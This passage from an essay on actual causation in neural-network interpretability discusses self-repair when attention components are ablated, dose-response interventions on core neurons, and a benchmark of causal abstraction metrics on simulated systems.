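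The other problem is that dependence isn't transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A, as with the hiker and the boulder. Halpern showed that C does depend on A in such a chain if A can produce every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller thinks individual neurons will seldom meet these conditions, because many neurons affect B and many paths bypass it.

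Researchers who keep only the components that affect the final output can miss the steps that lead up to an important one. An earlier explanation of how the small language model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists included a component that recognises sequences, but nothing that led to it. Mueller used that component's activity as the outcome instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of components that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. Mueller also found components that respond to citations, but these might only reflect the texts used in the test.

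Halpern's definition handles the redundant neurons by counting the two together as one cause, but finding causes under this definition is difficult because the search is so large. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) covers models with up to 28 yes-or-no variables. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, to the witness or to neither, so the largest models have 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. The paper's algorithm rules out large groups of combinations at once and finds every cause within three minutes.

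They look for causes among the input features, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, and not among the parts of the network. But they compare verdicts from two models. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring how the features affect one another more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were spurious. Neither model is an abstraction of the other, so this doesn't measure how abstraction changes verdicts, but it shows that researchers can count disagreements between two models' verdicts.

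### Components that seem to take over

Some networks seem to contain a real case of Suzy and Billy, in which one cause pre-empts another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual sentences, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other sentences. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the original answer than before.

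They also measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly added to the score of the model's preferred word, and by how much that score fell when they replaced the output. For most sentences and layers the second number was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the output can also disrupt later layers. The first measure corresponds to holding all later layers at their actual values, as a witness does, while the second is the but-for test. The two measures differ for the same reason that Suzy's throw fails the but-for test but still counts as a cause.

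*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several sizes and families. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot and, according to the paper, probably had no single mechanism.

More recent work suggests that much of it does. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. They changed the values of these core neurons in steps, instead of just removing the neurons. The steps went from the normal value (a dose of +1), through the midpoint between the values for the two statements (0), to the value for the other statement (−1). The last step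 is an interchange intervention.

A component that switched on only when the core failed would stay at its normal level for a while and then jump. Instead, the contribution of most later components changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose.

This was true of 68 of the 81 later components tested. For 52 of these, γ was negative, which means they counteract the core in the unmodified network too. Weakening the core also weakens this counteracting effect, which looks like compensation. In the smaller model GPT-2, on the task where researchers first noticed backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven counteracted the signal.

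Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at doses in between. That is good evidence of a gradual response, though other smooth curves might fit as well. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words about truth, so the proportion of components that oppose the core may differ elsewhere.

These components are therefore more like a brake that presses harder the faster a car goes than like Billy, whose rock could have broken the bottle by itself. But a coarse model that leaves them out can still miss a cause. Suppose the rest of a network gives an answer a lead of 2 points, a core neuron adds 10, and a counterweight subtracts 40 percent of whatever the core adds. The lead is 2 + 10 − 4 = 8. If we remove the core, the counterweight falls to zero and the lead is 2, so the answer stays the same. If we remove the core but hold the counterweight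 at −4, the lead is −2 and the answer changes, so the core's activity is a cause under the modified definition. A coarse model that drops the counterweight and has the core add 6 points correctly predicts the answer with and without the core, but the core is no longer a cause in that model.

"Removing a component" is also ambiguous in the same way as "lowering total cholesterol", because it can mean setting a neuron to zero or setting it to its average value. Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose corresponding to each intervention varies from one sentence to the next, so two researchers who remove the same neuron can get different results.

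### Thirty metrics and six broken explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, from July 2026, tests how well different metrics distinguish good coarse models from bad ones. It uses ten simulated systems for which people already agree on the right coarse explanation, including a gas, predators and their prey, a gene network, a 1970s computer processor and a small neural network compiled from a known program. The researchers made broken explanations for each system and compared more than thirty metrics, from simple prediction error to measures of causal abstraction. Only the causal metrics reliably separated the good explanations from the bad.

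The study introduces a metric called the causal abstraction error. It samples interventions at random and averages the distance between the coarse model's result and the summary of the fine model's result. It also changes variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they really are irrelevant. Six smaller experiments, each with 100 runs, show why this matters:

| What is wrong with the explanation | Interchange accuracy detects it? | Abstraction error, ignoring omitted variables | Full abstraction error |
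|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the prey | No | No | Yes |
| Omitted variables form a backup path | No | No | Yes |
| An intermediate value is wrong, and a later error cancels it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intermediate step wrongly affects the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intermediate step wrongly has no effect on the output | No | Yes | Yes |

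The last two results for interchange accuracy are surprising. As *Causal Abstraction* defines it, the score should not detect the fifth error, because it is computed using only values that some input produces. It should detect the sixth, because copying the intermediate value from another input changes the output in the fine model but not in the coarse one. The study probably implemented the score differently.

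For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for the causal metrics to detect a broken explanation. Rare errors take more tests. If an explanation fails in one case in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

The abstraction error can compare two models context by context, but the experiments only partly do so. All the coarse models in the benchmark are deterministic. When the fine model is also deterministic, models that agree after every intervention also agree on counterfactuals. But the gas simulation draws new random numbers for every run, so the study can compare only the distributions of results. Such a comparison can't distinguish the two models in the coin example. The study leaves to future work counterfactual tests of coarse models that have their own randomness.

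None of its metrics compares verdicts about actual causes, and a low abstraction error doesn't guarantee that they match. In the rock-throwing example, the full metric would detect a coarse model that omits the two hits, since changing an omitted hit can change whether the bottle breaks. But the model that merges the hits has zero error if one samples interventions on the coarse variables, even though it doesn't preserve the verdict about Suzy.

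No published experiment on neural networks or simulated systems seems to have measured how often a fine model and a coarse model yield the same judgments about actual causes. Researchers could do this now for small systems of yes-or-no variables, such as logic circuits, by listing every actual cause in both models and counting the differences.
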